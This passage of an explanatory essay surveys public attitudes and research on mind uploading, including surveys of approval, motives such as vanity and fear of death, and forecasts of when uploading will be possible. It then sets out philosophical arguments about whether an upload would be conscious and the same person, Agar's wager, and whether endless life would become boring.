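The overall average was 4.2, just above the middle of the scale. Even believers in an afterlife were close to neutral, so the groups differed more in how much they approved of uploading than in whether they accepted or condemned it. About two-thirds of the participants were atheists or agnostics, and a more religious sample would probably have approved less.

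Expecting to live on after death explains why someone would have no use for uploading, but not why they would think it wrong for others. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that some believers see the length of a life as God's decision, so that both suicide and endless life would be cheating. Some of Thornton's participants said much the same, including one who thought that humans "should not try to be God".

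People who felt that their lives mattered also approved of uploading less. The correlation between approval and agreement with statements such as "Even considering how big the universe is, I can say that my life matters" was −0.19. Having clear goals or feeling that life makes sense was more weakly linked to approval, and these links disappeared once the researchers accounted for mattering. Feeling that one's life matters was associated with lower approval among both believers and non-believers, and the decline was steepest among people who were unsure about an afterlife.

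One explanation is that people who expect to leave a legacy feel less need for technological immortality. Another is that people who feel their lives matter may regard the human body as sacred. The study measured only whether people think uploading is right, which is what the second explanation addresses. The first is about whether people want to upload. To find out whether a sense of mattering makes them less eager, researchers would have to ask them about their own wishes.

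### Rescued patient or new machine?

The public may also have a say in whether anyone can be uploaded. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis and Ladak (2024) surveyed nationally representative samples of American adults in 2021 and 2023, with 3,500 responses in total. In 2023, 69% supported a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI that can have feelings and experiences, and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Opposition to building digital minds had grown since 2021. Still, 38% favoured legal rights for sentient AI.

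An upload that worked as its owner hoped would be a sentient mind running on a computer, so a broadly written ban could cover it. But people may not think of an uploaded relative as AI. In the cryopreservation survey, where the story is about saving someone who has died, only 4% of respondents wanted to make the practice illegal, although 14% believed most other people did. The Helsinki story is closer to that case than to a new machine, because readers follow one man from his body into the computer. Their fairly mild reactions may therefore be a poor guide to how the public would respond to a company running thousands of copies of its best employee.

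## Is the wish to be uploaded vanity, fear of death or a substitute for religion?

Critics often suspect that people want uploading out of vanity, fear of death or a need to replace religion, rather than for the reasons they give. The evidence for vanity is the weakest, and there is a little more for fear of death. Uploading resembles religious hope in some ways. Nearly all the data come from ordinary people judging an imaginary scientist, so they are weak evidence about the motives of people who pay for preservation or start companies.

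### Three kinds of vanity

Johannes Jaeger raised the question of vanity in a talk at a symposium in Vienna in February 2026. In *The myth of mind uploading*, an essay in Flux based on the talk, Jaeger asks whether it is "a bit arrogant" to presume that your own life is worth extending forever, and whether we should make space for those who come after us. Jaeger then sets both doubts aside and argues that uploading cannot work. Both doubts are common, though, and people who call uploading vain can mean at least three things. They may think that the person overrates the value of their own survival, wants to be admired or remembered, or refuses to make room for others.

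Buben (2017), in *Personal Immortality in Transhumanism and Ancient Indian Philosophy*, finds a radical argument against valuing one's own survival so highly. According to the Upanishads, early texts of Hindu philosophy, a person's memories, relationships and character are superficial, while the true self has no individual features and is identical with the reality underlying everything. Early Buddhists denied that such a self exists and saw a person as a passing collection of bodily states, feelings and thoughts. A common image for rebirth is a candle that lights the next one before it goes out. According to both traditions, people who long to preserve their personality have misunderstood what they are, and the longing ties them to a life of suffering.

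This argument applies to modest people as much as to conceited ones. It is an objection to longing for a long life rather than to living one. Buben points out that some texts describe enlightened people who continue to exist as individuals but no longer care whether they do. By the same reasoning, a patient should not cling to the hope of a heart transplant.

Few people who call uploading arrogant would call a heart patient arrogant for seeking treatment. Buben similarly argues that many of the Christians, Jews and Muslims who accuse transhumanists of playing God accept pacemakers and surgery, so they cannot consistently condemn others for wanting to postpone death further. The comparison with medicine is less convincing for someone who wants to live forever, because medicine only postpones death. But the bioethicist James Hughes, whom Buben quotes, says that most transhumanists use "immortality"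 to mean a very long life, and more of Thornton's participants wanted a fixed extension than wanted immortality.

Wanting to live is also different from thinking oneself important. Someone who falls into a river and shouts for help hasn't first decided that they deserve rescue more than other people do. In 2023 Laakasuo and colleagues found that approval of uploading was lower among people who feel that their lives matter in the universe. One might expect it to be higher among them if uploading appealed mainly to people with an inflated sense of their own importance.

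That result is only weak evidence against vanity. It accounts for less than 4% of the differences in approval, and people can feel that their lives matter without being vain, for example because they are raising children. People who feel insignificant may also hope that uploading would make them significant, which a critic could call vanity too.

### Do narcissists want to be uploaded?

Psychologists' measures of narcissism capture the desire for admiration more directly. Laakasuo and colleagues found a near-zero correlation between narcissism and approval of mind uploading. The margin of error runs from about −0.07 to 0.05, so the study would probably have detected even a modest link. *Attitudes towards AI*, a later study of personality and opinions about AI, calls the result surprising, since narcissists might be expected to like the idea of preserving part of themselves for eternity.

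But that research measured moral approval, and a study that asked about personal use had a different result. *Dark personality traits linked to a greater desire to enhance oneself* (Dolan, 2022) describes how Elena Schönthaler and colleagues presented 450 people with five imaginary ways to improve their mental abilities: a drug, two kinds of brain stimulation, genetic enhancement and mind uploading. More narcissistic people were more willing to use such methods. So were people with vulnerable narcissism, a more insecure and defensive form of the trait.

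The links were weak, and Dolan reports them for the methods as a group, with no separate figure for uploading. So narcissists might be keen on a drug that makes them cleverer but indifferent to uploading. In their smaller study from the same university, Grinschgl and colleagues found almost no connection (−0.02) between vulnerable narcissism and how positively people described the consequences of uploading. They did not ask whether people would use it, so both results can be right.

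None of these studies can show whether advocates or company founders are vain. Laakasuo and colleagues recommend repeating their research with people who identify as transhumanists. Even if founders of uploading companies turned out to be unusually narcissistic, researchers would need to compare them with founders of other companies, because raising money for any unproven product probably takes a lot of self-confidence.

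Someone who mainly wants to be remembered also has easier options. A book or a building would do, and neither requires a brain scan.

### Making room for others

Many advocates want other people to survive too, which is one reply to the charge of selfishness. Song wants to bring parents and grandparents along, and Thornton's participants ranked being there for loved ones as the greatest benefit. Laakasuo and colleagues quote Bostrom's description of transhumanism as having a "humanistic concern for the welfare of all humans", though some of its followers may not share that concern.

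But extending the offer to everyone makes the problem of room worse. An upload would not need farmland or a house, but on the 2026 estimate its chips would cost about $350 million a year, and the world has enough chips for only about 2,100 uploads. The first uploads would use resources that could keep a great many other people alive.

This is a better objection than the charge of arrogance because it doesn't depend on guessing what anyone feels. It would also apply to a humble person whose family paid for the upload, and it would largely disappear if hardware became cheap. Health services already face a similar question when they decide how much to spend on one patient.

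### What terror management theory predicts

García-Barranquero (2021), in *Transhumanist Immortality*, admits to an "almost daily concern" about dying and argues that the promise of immortality is attractive because people fear death. People who are frightened enough may accept any kind of life, because anything seems better than nothing.

Terror management theory is the best-known psychological account of how such fear might work. People want to live but know they will die, and the theory holds that they control the resulting terror in two main ways. Some believe in literal immortality, such as a soul that survives the body. People can also find symbolic immortality in something that will outlast them, such as their children, their work or their country. To test the theory, experimenters remind some participants that they will die and then measure how strongly they defend their beliefs and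 culture.

Uploading would be literal immortality that doesn't require a god or a soul. The theory therefore suggests that it should comfort atheists, who expect no afterlife, more than believers. Two earlier studies that Laakasuo and colleagues summarise fit this prediction. In one, religious people considered medical immortality less plausible than non-religious people did. In the other, the prospect of indefinite life extension made atheists less afraid of death, while the idea of an immortal soul did not. The second paper's title describes the result a little differently, as a weaker urge to defend one's worldview after a reminder of death. Researchers in this field take that urge as a sign of fear.

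In the Helsinki survey, approval of uploading was highest among people who expected nothing after death. This does not show that they were afraid of death, because a calm atheist who enjoys life also has more use for uploading than someone who expects to go to heaven.

Laakasuo and colleagues proposed that a sense of mattering works as symbolic immortality. If so, it should make the most difference to people who expect no afterlife, since they have no other kind of immortality to rely on. But in the same survey, as the sense of mattering rose, approval fell about as steeply among believers (−0.20) as among people who expected nothing after death (−0.18). The results for people who were unsure fit the idea better. Those who felt they mattered little approved about as much as non-believers, while those who felt they mattered a lot had views closer to those of believers.

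Direct measures of fear give the theory little support, since the results for death anxiety were weak in both the Helsinki and cryopreservation surveys. According to *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload*, a forum post about the Helsinki research, older people disapproved more than younger people did, even though they are closer to death. However, they have probably also had less exposure to science fiction, which is associated with approval.

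Supporters of the theory can reply that the fear is partly unconscious, so people may not report it on a questionnaire. An experiment could test this by reminding half the participants of death before asking all of them whether they would upload. The Helsinki studies did not do this. Such an experiment might still be hard to interpret, because Many Labs 4, a 21-laboratory project, failed to reproduce one of the theory's classic results.

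### Fear of dying and love of life

Fear of death would not by itself explain a wish to live forever. García-Barranquero discusses an argument by Bostrom, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People normally value being alive.
2. So they normally do not want to die.
3. So they have an implicit desire for their lives to continue indefinitely.
4. So they normally want to live, potentially, forever.

The philosopher Michael Hauskeller uses the term "immortalist fallacy" for the assumption that someone who doesn't want to die must want to live forever. García-Barranquero adds that people judge under their present circumstances. A healthy person may not want to die today and may expect to feel the same tomorrow, but that doesn't settle what they would want after 1,000 years.

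Fear of dying is hard to separate from love of life, since both make people want to survive. However, a terrified person should be less particular about how they survive. Thornton's participants were particular about both the kind of body they would have and being a copy. They seem to have been imagining a life and asking whether they would enjoy it, more than trying to survive in any form. But they were filling in a survey, and some might be less particular if a doctor had just told them they were dying.

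Even a strong fear of death would not make the wish unreasonable. Many people get tested for cancer because they are afraid of it, and their fear doesn't make the tests worthless. Fear is a problem when it stops someone from asking whether a treatment works.

### A rapture for nerds

The comparison with religion is an old one, nicknamed the "Rapture of the Nerds" after the belief that Jesus will carry faithful Christians up to heaven. In De Gruyter's *Can We Cheat Death via Mind-Uploading?*, Georg Gasser, a philosopher who also studied theology, suggests that uploading may express a secular hope for eternal life more than sound scientific reasoning. He sees an important difference in that religious people receive eternal life humbly as a gift, whereas transhumanists intend to achieve it themselves.

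In a 2008 article about what he called "Apocalyptic AI", Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared the predictions of writers such as Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world.

| | Apocalyptic belief | AI futurism |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil powers rule and the faithful suffer | Bodies decay and brains are limited |
| What will come | A new world that God creates | A world of machine intelligence |
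| What people will become | Immortals with purified bodies | Minds running on machines |
| Why it will happen | God has promised it | Technology keeps advancing |

Some of these parallels are so broad that they also fit a campaign to eradicate malaria, which begins with suffering and looks forward to a better world. The resemblance to religion is closer when people expect one event to end death for everyone and feel sure it will come soon.

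The novelist Damien Broderick answers the charge of "crypto-religious hope" in the introduction to Blackford and Broderick's essay collection. He admits that uploading echoes reincarnation but denies that they have anything significant in common. Reincarnation requires a non-material essence that moves from one body to another, whereas uploading assumes that the mind is just the workings of the brain, which engineers could in principle copy.

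Broderick also disputes the idea that advocates hate their bodies. Many do dislike the body's limitations, he says, but others simply want more life. His example is the philosopher Max More, who intends to upload and explore the stars. More wrote in the 1990s that he was in the gym five days a week. In 2013, while running the cryonics company Alcor, he reported that he could leg-press 720 pounds 15 times. One example doesn't prove much about a movement, but More is a counterexample to the claim that everyone who wants to leave the body despises it.

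Broderick is right that a hope can resemble a religious one and have different grounds. Researchers can test whether a scan captures a fly's wiring or whether a model predicts what the fly does, but those tests could not show whether an upload is conscious. Flux calls the belief that minds are computations "a cult", and Jaeger's reason is that no experiment could test it. The comparison with faith is most convincing here, but it also applies to Jaeger. The essay's subtitle is "Minds are what bodies do", and no experiment could confirm that an upload lacked a mind because it lacked a living body.

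Uploading is also a poor match for some religions. The Indian texts that Buben discusses recommend giving up the attachment that makes people want to preserve themselves. Some transhumanists don't share that attachment and would welcome merging into a single intelligence that spreads through the universe, or would accept machines replacing humanity. Merging is closer to the Upanishads than to Christianity, and neither outcome would satisfy someone who wanted to survive as themselves.

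### Do people predict that they will be saved just in time?

An embarrassing motive for wanting to be uploaded has no effect on whether engineers can emulate a brain. But it may affect when people expect uploading to become possible, especially if they will die unless it happens soon.

*The Maes-Garreau Point* (Kelly, 2007) traces this suspicion to Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. Some of her colleagues expected to put their minds into computers. They thought the first superhuman AI would quickly work out how to do it, so they only had to stay alive until then. For a talk in 1993, Maes collected public predictions of uploading and compared each date with the year when the forecaster would turn 70. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the two matched in every case.

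All these colleagues were men. Maes suggested that women might feel less need for uploading because pregnancy and birth gave them a more biological way of making a copy of themselves. The Helsinki research points to interest in science fiction as a more ordinary explanation, at least for approval of uploading.

Maes did not keep her data, so Kelly gathered a new set of predictions about the singularity. About half placed it within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming that everyone lived to 100. That assumption is generous, since it would have Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, living to at least 97 to see the singularity he expects in 2045. Kelly nevertheless proposed a general law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, that most of the favourable predictions people make about future technology fall within their own lifetimes.

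Maes found that predicted dates clustered near the end of the forecaster's life, while Kelly's law says only that they fall within the forecaster's lifetime. Kelly also offers an explanation that has nothing to do with wanting to be saved. People find it hard to imagine the world after their own death, so they may picture the future arriving while they are still alive.

### Armstrong and Sotala's test

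*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 95 predictions of when AI would match human abilities. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. For 55 of them, the forecaster's year of death could be estimated. If Maes's pattern applied to AI, most of these predictions should have fallen close to that estimated year of death.

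Only 12 of the 55 predictions, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. That is not much more than chance, since about 18% would have fallen in that window if the predictions had been spread evenly over the 30 years before and after the expected death. In a simpler count that bears on Kelly's version, Sotala assumed that people live to 80 and found that 31 of 65 predictions fell within the forecaster's lifetime and 34 after it.

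AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes another test using a later version of the data. If forecasters expected AI just before they died, then:

predicted wait for AI ≈ years the forecaster has left

Age and predicted wait were practically uncorrelated (−0.017). If fear of death shaped the predictions, older people should have predicted much shorter waits, because they have fewer years left.

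Armstrong and Sotala did find signs of a different bias. About a third of expert predictions (21 of 62) put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 predictions by non-experts. Earlier predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. One explanation is that a date about 20 years away is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important now, but too distant for a failed prediction to embarrass them during their career. If so, the bias would come more from professional convenience than from fear of death.

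These tests do not rule out wishful thinking in forecasts of uploading. AI Impacts points out that human-level AI would not directly save anyone from dying, whereas uploading might, so wishful thinking could be stronger in forecasts of uploading. Maes's original claim was about uploading, and her data are gone. Hopeful statements are easy to find. In Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future* (2026), an admirer of Kurzweil writes that the 2045 singularity is "within the lifespan of everyone reading this", although readers in their nineties are unlikely to live that long.

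The neuroscientists who answered the 2025 survey on memory were much less hopeful. Their median date for emulating a human brain was around 2125, by which time they will probably all have died. They certainly knew more about brains than Maes's colleagues did, and they may have had less personal interest in an early date.

People who plan to have their brains stored can wait for centuries, so even the wishful thinkers among them have no reason to insist that uploading will come soon. They do have a reason to overestimate the chance that a stored brain keeps its memories, and the companies that store brains have a financial reason to do the same. To test these customers for bias, researchers would have to compare their estimates of success with those of neuroscientists who have not signed up.

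Armstrong and Sotala recommend trusting predictions more if they include intermediate steps that other people can check, and they cite Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap as a good example. A forecaster who expects human uploads by 2045 should therefore be able to say when to expect an uploaded worm that learns, then a fly and a mouse. If those dates pass without success, that is evidence against the forecast, regardless of how much its author wanted to live.

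## Would an upload satisfy the wishes behind it?

Someone who wants to survive by uploading needs the upload to be conscious and to be the same person. Philosophers disagree about whether any upload could be either. A mere copy could still finish the person's novel or comfort their family, although a model that only imitates the person might do some of that almost as well.

### Dave and his copy

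Chalmers imagines that a scanner uploads a man called Dave without harming him. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. Most people would let BioDave keep Dave's house and friends, on the grounds that BioDave is Dave. This leads to an argument that nobody survives destructive scanning:

1. If the scan leaves Dave's brain intact, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in that case, then DigiDave is not Dave when the scan destroys the brain.
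3. So Dave does not survive destructive scanning.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci draws the same conclusion more bluntly, writing that if the only difference is that the original dies, "we just committed suicide (or murder, as the case may be)". A review of his chapter from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) quotes the remark and notes that Chalmers had already made the argument.

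In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?*, published in Nautilus, the philosopher Susan Schneider illustrates the problem with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to move him into an android body. He lies in the scanner looking forward to his new life, and then a doctor tells him he can come out. He still has the tumour, and somebody else is living in the android body he paid for.

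Schneider concludes that the android can share Jake's mental pattern without being Jake. A person may also have to follow a continuous path through space and time. Jake walks out of the laboratory, while the android's path begins somewhere else. If Schneider is right, no upload made from a scan is the person scanned, and only people who wanted to leave a replacement would have a reason to pay for one.

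Carboncopies' *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* objects that people consider only the view of Jake, who is sure the procedure failed. The android remembers getting into the scanner and waking up cured, so it is just as sure that the procedure worked. The objection is fair, but it shows only that neither of them can settle the question by how sure they feel.

The idea that a person could survive as an upload also faces a logical problem. Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, points out that a technician could load Dave's scan into two computers. If Dave is identical to each upload, the two uploads must be identical to each other, which is impossible because there are two of them. One common answer is that Dave survives as an upload only if there is no rival copy. His survival would then depend on whether somebody in another room ran a second copy. Olson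 adds that if any rival copy would end a person's existence, Martians could end yours by secretly scanning and copying your brain, without interrupting your thoughts.

Supporters can say that a living body takes priority over any copy. But then they have to explain why the body matters so much when it survives the scan and not at all when the scan destroys it.

Some people think of the mind as like a novel, which survives the loss of any one printed copy. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract in this way, and that a person could then have many instances, just as a book has many copies. Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, objects that the comparison leaves out the reader. Two people absorbed in the same page at the same pace are still two people, even though they may have the same thoughts for a while.

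### Does it have to be you?

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity may not be what matters. Suppose surgeons put the two halves of someone's brain into different bodies, and both halves work well. The original person can't be identical to both of the resulting people, but it seems wrong to call the operation a death when both transplants succeeded. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity, in which memories, intentions and character carry on, and that one person can have this relation to two successors.

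A mother considering an upload because she wants to see her children grow up could therefore ask whether she cares about anything the upload would lack. It would remember and love her children, and it would be there as they grew up. Some people would find that enough, but Jake has a continuer of this kind and is still horrified, because he is going to die of his tumour.

Chalmers considers Parfit's approach the best reply to the argument about BioDave and DigiDave. But the approach has awkward consequences. If Dave survives as both, it is unclear why only BioDave should get the house.

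Chalmers also cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter. Of these, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31% towards the view that the traveller dies. The split was 67% for survival and 22% for death among those who thought that psychological continuity makes someone the same person, but 12% for survival and 70% for death among those who thought that a person is a living organism or brain. Support for surviving an upload would probably be lower, because an upload, unlike the duplicate, has no biological brain.

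### One per cent a month

Chalmers's case for survival starts with gradual replacement. Each month, surgeons replace another 1% of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that does the same job, until nothing biological is left after 100 months. Replacing 1% does not seem to turn Dave into somebody else, and if he is the same person after every step, he is the same person at the end.

Anyone who thinks one of the steps kills Dave has to say which one. Chalmers suggests making the steps smaller, down to a single neuron. It is hard to believe that replacing one neuron could kill a person, since people lose neurons every day and nobody thinks this kills them.

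A critic can answer that similar reasoning would prove that a man who loses one hair at a time never goes bald. Perhaps survival comes in degrees, and Dave slowly disappears over the 100 months. Chalmers accepts this possibility but asks why it wouldn't also apply to ordinary life, in which the brain gradually replaces its own matter. He adds that Dave could stay awake throughout. If each moment of experience leads into the next, a single stream of consciousness runs from beginning to end, which is strong evidence that Dave is still there.

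The next step is to speed the process up. If Dave can survive a replacement that takes years, he can presumably survive one that takes hours, then minutes, then seconds. Eventually the surgeons replace the whole brain at once, which is hard to distinguish from destructive scanning. This argument contradicts the one about BioDave and DigiDave, so at least one of them is wrong. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual replacement. He leans towards thinking they would survive destructive scanning too, but he would hesitate before trying it.

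Schneider and the philosopher Joseph Corabi are pessimistic about both methods because they think gradual replacement raises exactly the same problems as the other. According to IEET, Pigliucci does not address gradual replacement, which leaves Chalmers's main argument unanswered.

The physicist Mark Gubrud criticises Moravec's version, in which the patient should feel no difference. Someone killed instantly by a bomb doesn't notice anything either, Gubrud argues, so failing to notice your death doesn't prove that you survived. That is a good objection to Moravec, but Chalmers's argument relies on consciousness continuing, and the bomb victim's consciousness ends.

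Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* defends the view that people could survive gradual replacement of their neurons but not a scan. Wiley and Koene had argued that this view makes no sense. They imagined replacing 1,000 neurons a second, which would take about 1,000 days, and then steadily increasing the speed. They saw no speed at which survival could plausibly stop, so they concluded that people survive at every speed or at none.

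Weber replies that the speed of replacement often matters for ordinary objects. A car that gets new parts over the years is still the same car, but if the mechanics throw all the parts away and build the same model from new ones, the owner has a new car. Weber explains the difference by arguing that an object lasts because its own earlier states cause its later ones. During gradual replacement, the rest of Dave's brain continues to shape what happens next, whereas after a scan, a stored file and a machine do so instead.

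Weber's account gives a reason to prefer gradual replacement, though causal connection comes in degrees, with no obvious point at which it becomes too weak. Gradual replacement is little help to people paying for brain preservation now, because it needs a working brain and someone would have to revive them first. If engineers could only scan the preserved brain, these customers would get the method philosophers trust less.

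### Would the upload feel anything?

Chalmers also uses gradual replacement to argue that an upload would be conscious. If each circuit does exactly what the neurons it replaced would have done, Dave talks and behaves as he always has. As the neurons are replaced, his consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay.

If consciousness vanished suddenly, one tiny replacement would end a full inner life. If it faded, Dave might at some stage see only in black and white while describing colours and sincerely believing that he saw them. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that consciousness stays. The argument assumes that a circuit can do everything relevant that a neuron does, which nobody has shown.

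In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011), the philosopher Nicholas Agar takes fading more seriously. He compares it to Alzheimer's disease in a patient with an electronic assistant that supplies every forgotten name. A patient who didn't know about the assistant couldn't tell how much of their mind had gone. Such ignorance is not absurd, since some people blinded by brain damage insist that they can see, although they bump into things, which Dave would not do.

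Jaeger rejects the whole approach. In an essay in Flux, he accuses advocates of an "abstraction fallacy", mistaking a map for the territory. A computer model contains patterns that scientists have abstracted from a continuous tangle of cellular, chemical, electrical and mechanical processes. He doesn't think those patterns would still be a mind if separated from the processes. The Athenians could replace the planks of Theseus's ship one by one because a ship has separate parts and a definite function, but Jaeger denies that a brain is that kind of machine.

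A simulated tornado doesn't wreck anything, however accurate the simulation, as Blackford says in his introduction to Blackford and Broderick's collection. Chalmers agrees that simulated rain is not wet, but points out that a simulated computer really is a computer. Some properties depend on how a thing is organised rather than what it is made of, and calling an emulation a map doesn't show whether consciousness is one of them.

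Pigliucci's more practical objection is that materials too different from living tissue may be unable to grow, form synapses and respond to chemicals as neurons do. An emulation could represent these processes without physically carrying them out, but it would still have to represent the right ones.

Even a conscious upload might not feel the way its original did. Hauskeller suggests that two brains with the same organisation might produce different experiences, just as two works of art can look identical but mean different things. He considers this unlikely but possible. He also says that the only way to find out whether an emulation would be conscious at all is to build one and see what happens.

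It is not clear whether an upload would be conscious. It would laugh, cry and insist that it was, but Agar points out that a perfect unconscious imitation would do the same. McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, argues that people on both sides overestimate what the scientific evidence shows, and that nobody is justified in taking either side.

Brain scientists are divided too. In 2026, MIT's McGovern Institute put the question to six of its researchers in *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* Ila Fiete thinks transferring consciousness could be possible. Alan Jasanoff finds it hard to imagine, since nobody can explain why brain activity feels like anything, but would "never say never". Caitlin Lienkaemper accepts that a very detailed simulation could in principle be conscious, but says no existing theory would justify trusting a test for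 consciousness. Jeffrey Brown, who works on brain mapping, worries that people might give up their health or independence for a model that is not really them.

### Agar's wager

Agar argues that such uncertainty is enough to make uploading irrational. He calls the argument Searle's Wager, after John Searle, who held that computers cannot think. It resembles Pascal's argument that people should bet on the existence of God.

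| | The upload is you and is conscious | The upload is not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| You stay biological | You live, with modest enhancements | You live, with modest enhancements |
| You upload and your brain is destroyed | You live, with much greater enhancements | You are dead |

The choice depends on how likely the upload is to work and how much better life would be. Let *p* be the probability that the upload is you and is conscious, *S* the value of staying and *U* the value of life as an upload. If death counts as zero, uploading is the better bet only if:

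p × U > S,  or  p > S ÷ U

The numbers below are invented, with 100 standing for the value of a healthy person's remaining life.

| Who is choosing | Staying (*S*) | Uploading, if it works (*U*) | *p* must be above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, expects a slightly better life | 100 | 110 | 91% |
| Healthy, expects a life twice as good | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| Terminally ill | 1 | 110 | 0.9% |

Agar's example is someone who is 80% sure that computers can think. With *p* at 80%, the healthy person who expects only a slightly better life should stay, because uploading is worth 88 on average, while the person who expects a life twice as good should upload. Doubts about identity make the bet worse. Someone who is 80% sure that the upload would be conscious, and 70% sure that a conscious upload would be them, should set *p* at only 56%.

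Agar therefore needs to show that *U* is not much larger than *S*. He points out that most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of $1 million than a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, even though both are worth $100,000 on average. The first million satisfies most of their desires. Likewise, people who were already healthy, long-lived and good at languages might not gain much from becoming millions of times more intelligent.

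People who upload to become more intelligent might end up worse off, because a greatly enhanced mind might have different concerns. Agar suspects that most parents would be as horrified to learn that they would stop caring about their children as to learn that they could no longer protect them. The problem is smaller if people change slowly. Chalmers thinks that a person could survive even a complete redesign if engineers made it one component at a time and each stage was psychologically continuous with the last.

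The calculation is very different for the dying. With *p* at 80%, uploading is worth 88 to the terminally ill person in the table, and staying is worth 1. Even with *p* at 1%, uploading would be the better choice. Agar concedes that uploading could be rational for someone with terminal cancer but expects few such people to face the choice. He thinks that before anyone can upload, new treatments will probably be adding more than a year to people's lives every year.

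If medicine takes longer than that, Agar's exception becomes the normal case. It already covers the people who pay for brain preservation, since they intend to use it only when they are about to die or have died. Thornton's participants, too, were asked what they would do if their body were dying.

But a dying person can have more to lose than a few months. *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011), a forum post about Agar's paper, mentions the danger that a sadist could copy an upload and torture the copies for what felt like aeons. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a life so bad that its value is −20,000. The average value of a successful upload then falls from 110 to about −91:

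0.99 × 110 + 0.01 × (−20,000) ≈ −91

In that case even a dying person should refuse to be uploaded, and the reason to refuse gets stronger as it becomes more likely that the upload would be them. Nobody can estimate this risk well, and a small change in the estimate can reverse the decision.

Levy (2011), in *Searle's wager*, objects that the principle of avoiding anything that might kill you would rule out far too much, such as driving to a restaurant. Levy also thinks uploading is less likely to mean death than Agar supposes. The first criticism works against the claim that any risk of death is reason enough to avoid uploading, but Agar's 2011 paper admits that a tiny probability might not be. The second criticism is more important because the healthy person's choice depends so heavily on *p*.

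The forum post's objection is that asking for the probability that you will "really go on" is confused. Parfit's view suggests why. If there is no deeper fact about whether the upload is you, *p* cannot measure your uncertainty about it. You would instead have to decide how much you value a future for someone psychologically continuous with you. A person who valued it almost as much as their own future would find uploading much more attractive than Agar does.

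### Would endless life become boring?

Suppose the upload is conscious and is you. In an essay in Flux, Jaeger says that nobody who had thought it through would want to live forever, and recommends the philosopher Bernard Williams's essay *The Makropulos Case* (1973). Williams discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who has been kept at the age of 42 for 300 years by an elixir. She has become bored and cold, because everything that could happen to a person like her already has. She refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

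Williams thinks the same would eventually happen to anyone. People have a reason to stay alive because of what he calls categorical desires, such as wanting to raise a child or write a symphony. Someone who lived forever would either keep the same character and eventually run out of such desires, or change so much that their present self would have no reason to look forward to the later life.

The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied that many pleasures are repeatable. Climbing a mountain just to prove that you can may be worth doing only once, but good food, music and friendship can stay enjoyable if you don't have them constantly. Changing over time need not be a problem either. A ten-year-old has good reason to want to reach 60, despite having little in common with the person they will be.

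An upload could get bored sooner than a biological person. At 1,000 times human speed, it would live through Makropulos's 300 years in less than four months. Biological people would not produce new books or films nearly fast enough to keep it entertained. It could run more slowly, or spend its time with other fast uploads. Engineers might also delete memories so that old pleasures felt new, but if they deleted enough, Williams's worry about becoming somebody else would return.

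Even if Williams is right, his argument does not count against living for another 50 or 500 years, but it is a good reason to insist on being able to stop. An upload would have the choice Makropulos had if it could switch itself off and no owner kept restarting it.

An uploaded life could disappoint for reasons other than boredom. Someone might upload to escape a painful body, but an accurate emulation would include the circuits for pain and fear. Jasanoff asks how a virtual mind would escape virtual equivalents of suffering and what would give its life purpose. Lienkaemper would not want to exist only as thoughts on a computer, because she thinks she is her body as much as her thoughts.

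### What a copy could still do

Olson imagines two societies that both have a scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain, made shortly before he died. The British society wants a replica to answer its long list of questions about his philosophy, but doesn't want to bring back Wittgenstein himself because it thinks he has suffered enough. The Austrian society wants the real Wittgenstein, to attract tourists. Olson argues that both would have to do exactly the same thing. If the result is only a replica, the British get what they wanted and the Austrians don't.

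An imitation model trained on Wittgenstein's books and letters could also answer the questions, though its answers about anything he never wrote down would be guesses. The advantage of an emulation is therefore greatest for people who left few records. But an emulation would be expensive. At the 2026 estimate of $40,000 an hour and five times human speed, 40 hours of Wittgenstein's time would take eight hours to run and cost $320,000, not counting the scan.

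Someone who only wants to leave a record does not need an upload. An imitation model could make their letters and recordings easier to search, but readers would need to know which answers came from this material. A model that made up the others could be a worse record than the originals.

Whether someone's work could continue without an emulation depends on how much of it requires that person. An imitation model could probably answer routine letters in their style. A highly skilled AI might need only the author's drafts and some notes to finish a novel. An emulation would be more useful if the author had planned the ending but told nobody. If the purpose was to have a trusted person check an AI's work, a model that merely sounded like that person would not be enough.

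The wish to comfort others is harder to judge, because the dying person and the family may want different things. Children who miss their father's voice might be consoled by a model that imitates him, provided they knew what it was. But a father who wants his children to have someone who loves them needs a conscious copy. Catherine Liang, another of the McGovern researchers, suggests that a model could imitate someone's memories, personality and behaviour closely enough to be a "digital descendant". The term describes what the family would receive without implying that the dead person had survived.

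Chalmers thinks a superintelligence could perhaps use writings, videos, medical scans and other people's memories to reconstruct something close to a working duplicate of someone whose brain nobody preserved. This is the most that Kurzweil could hope for in his father's case. The duplicate would raise the same question of identity as any other upload, and the machine would also have to guess whatever the records left out.

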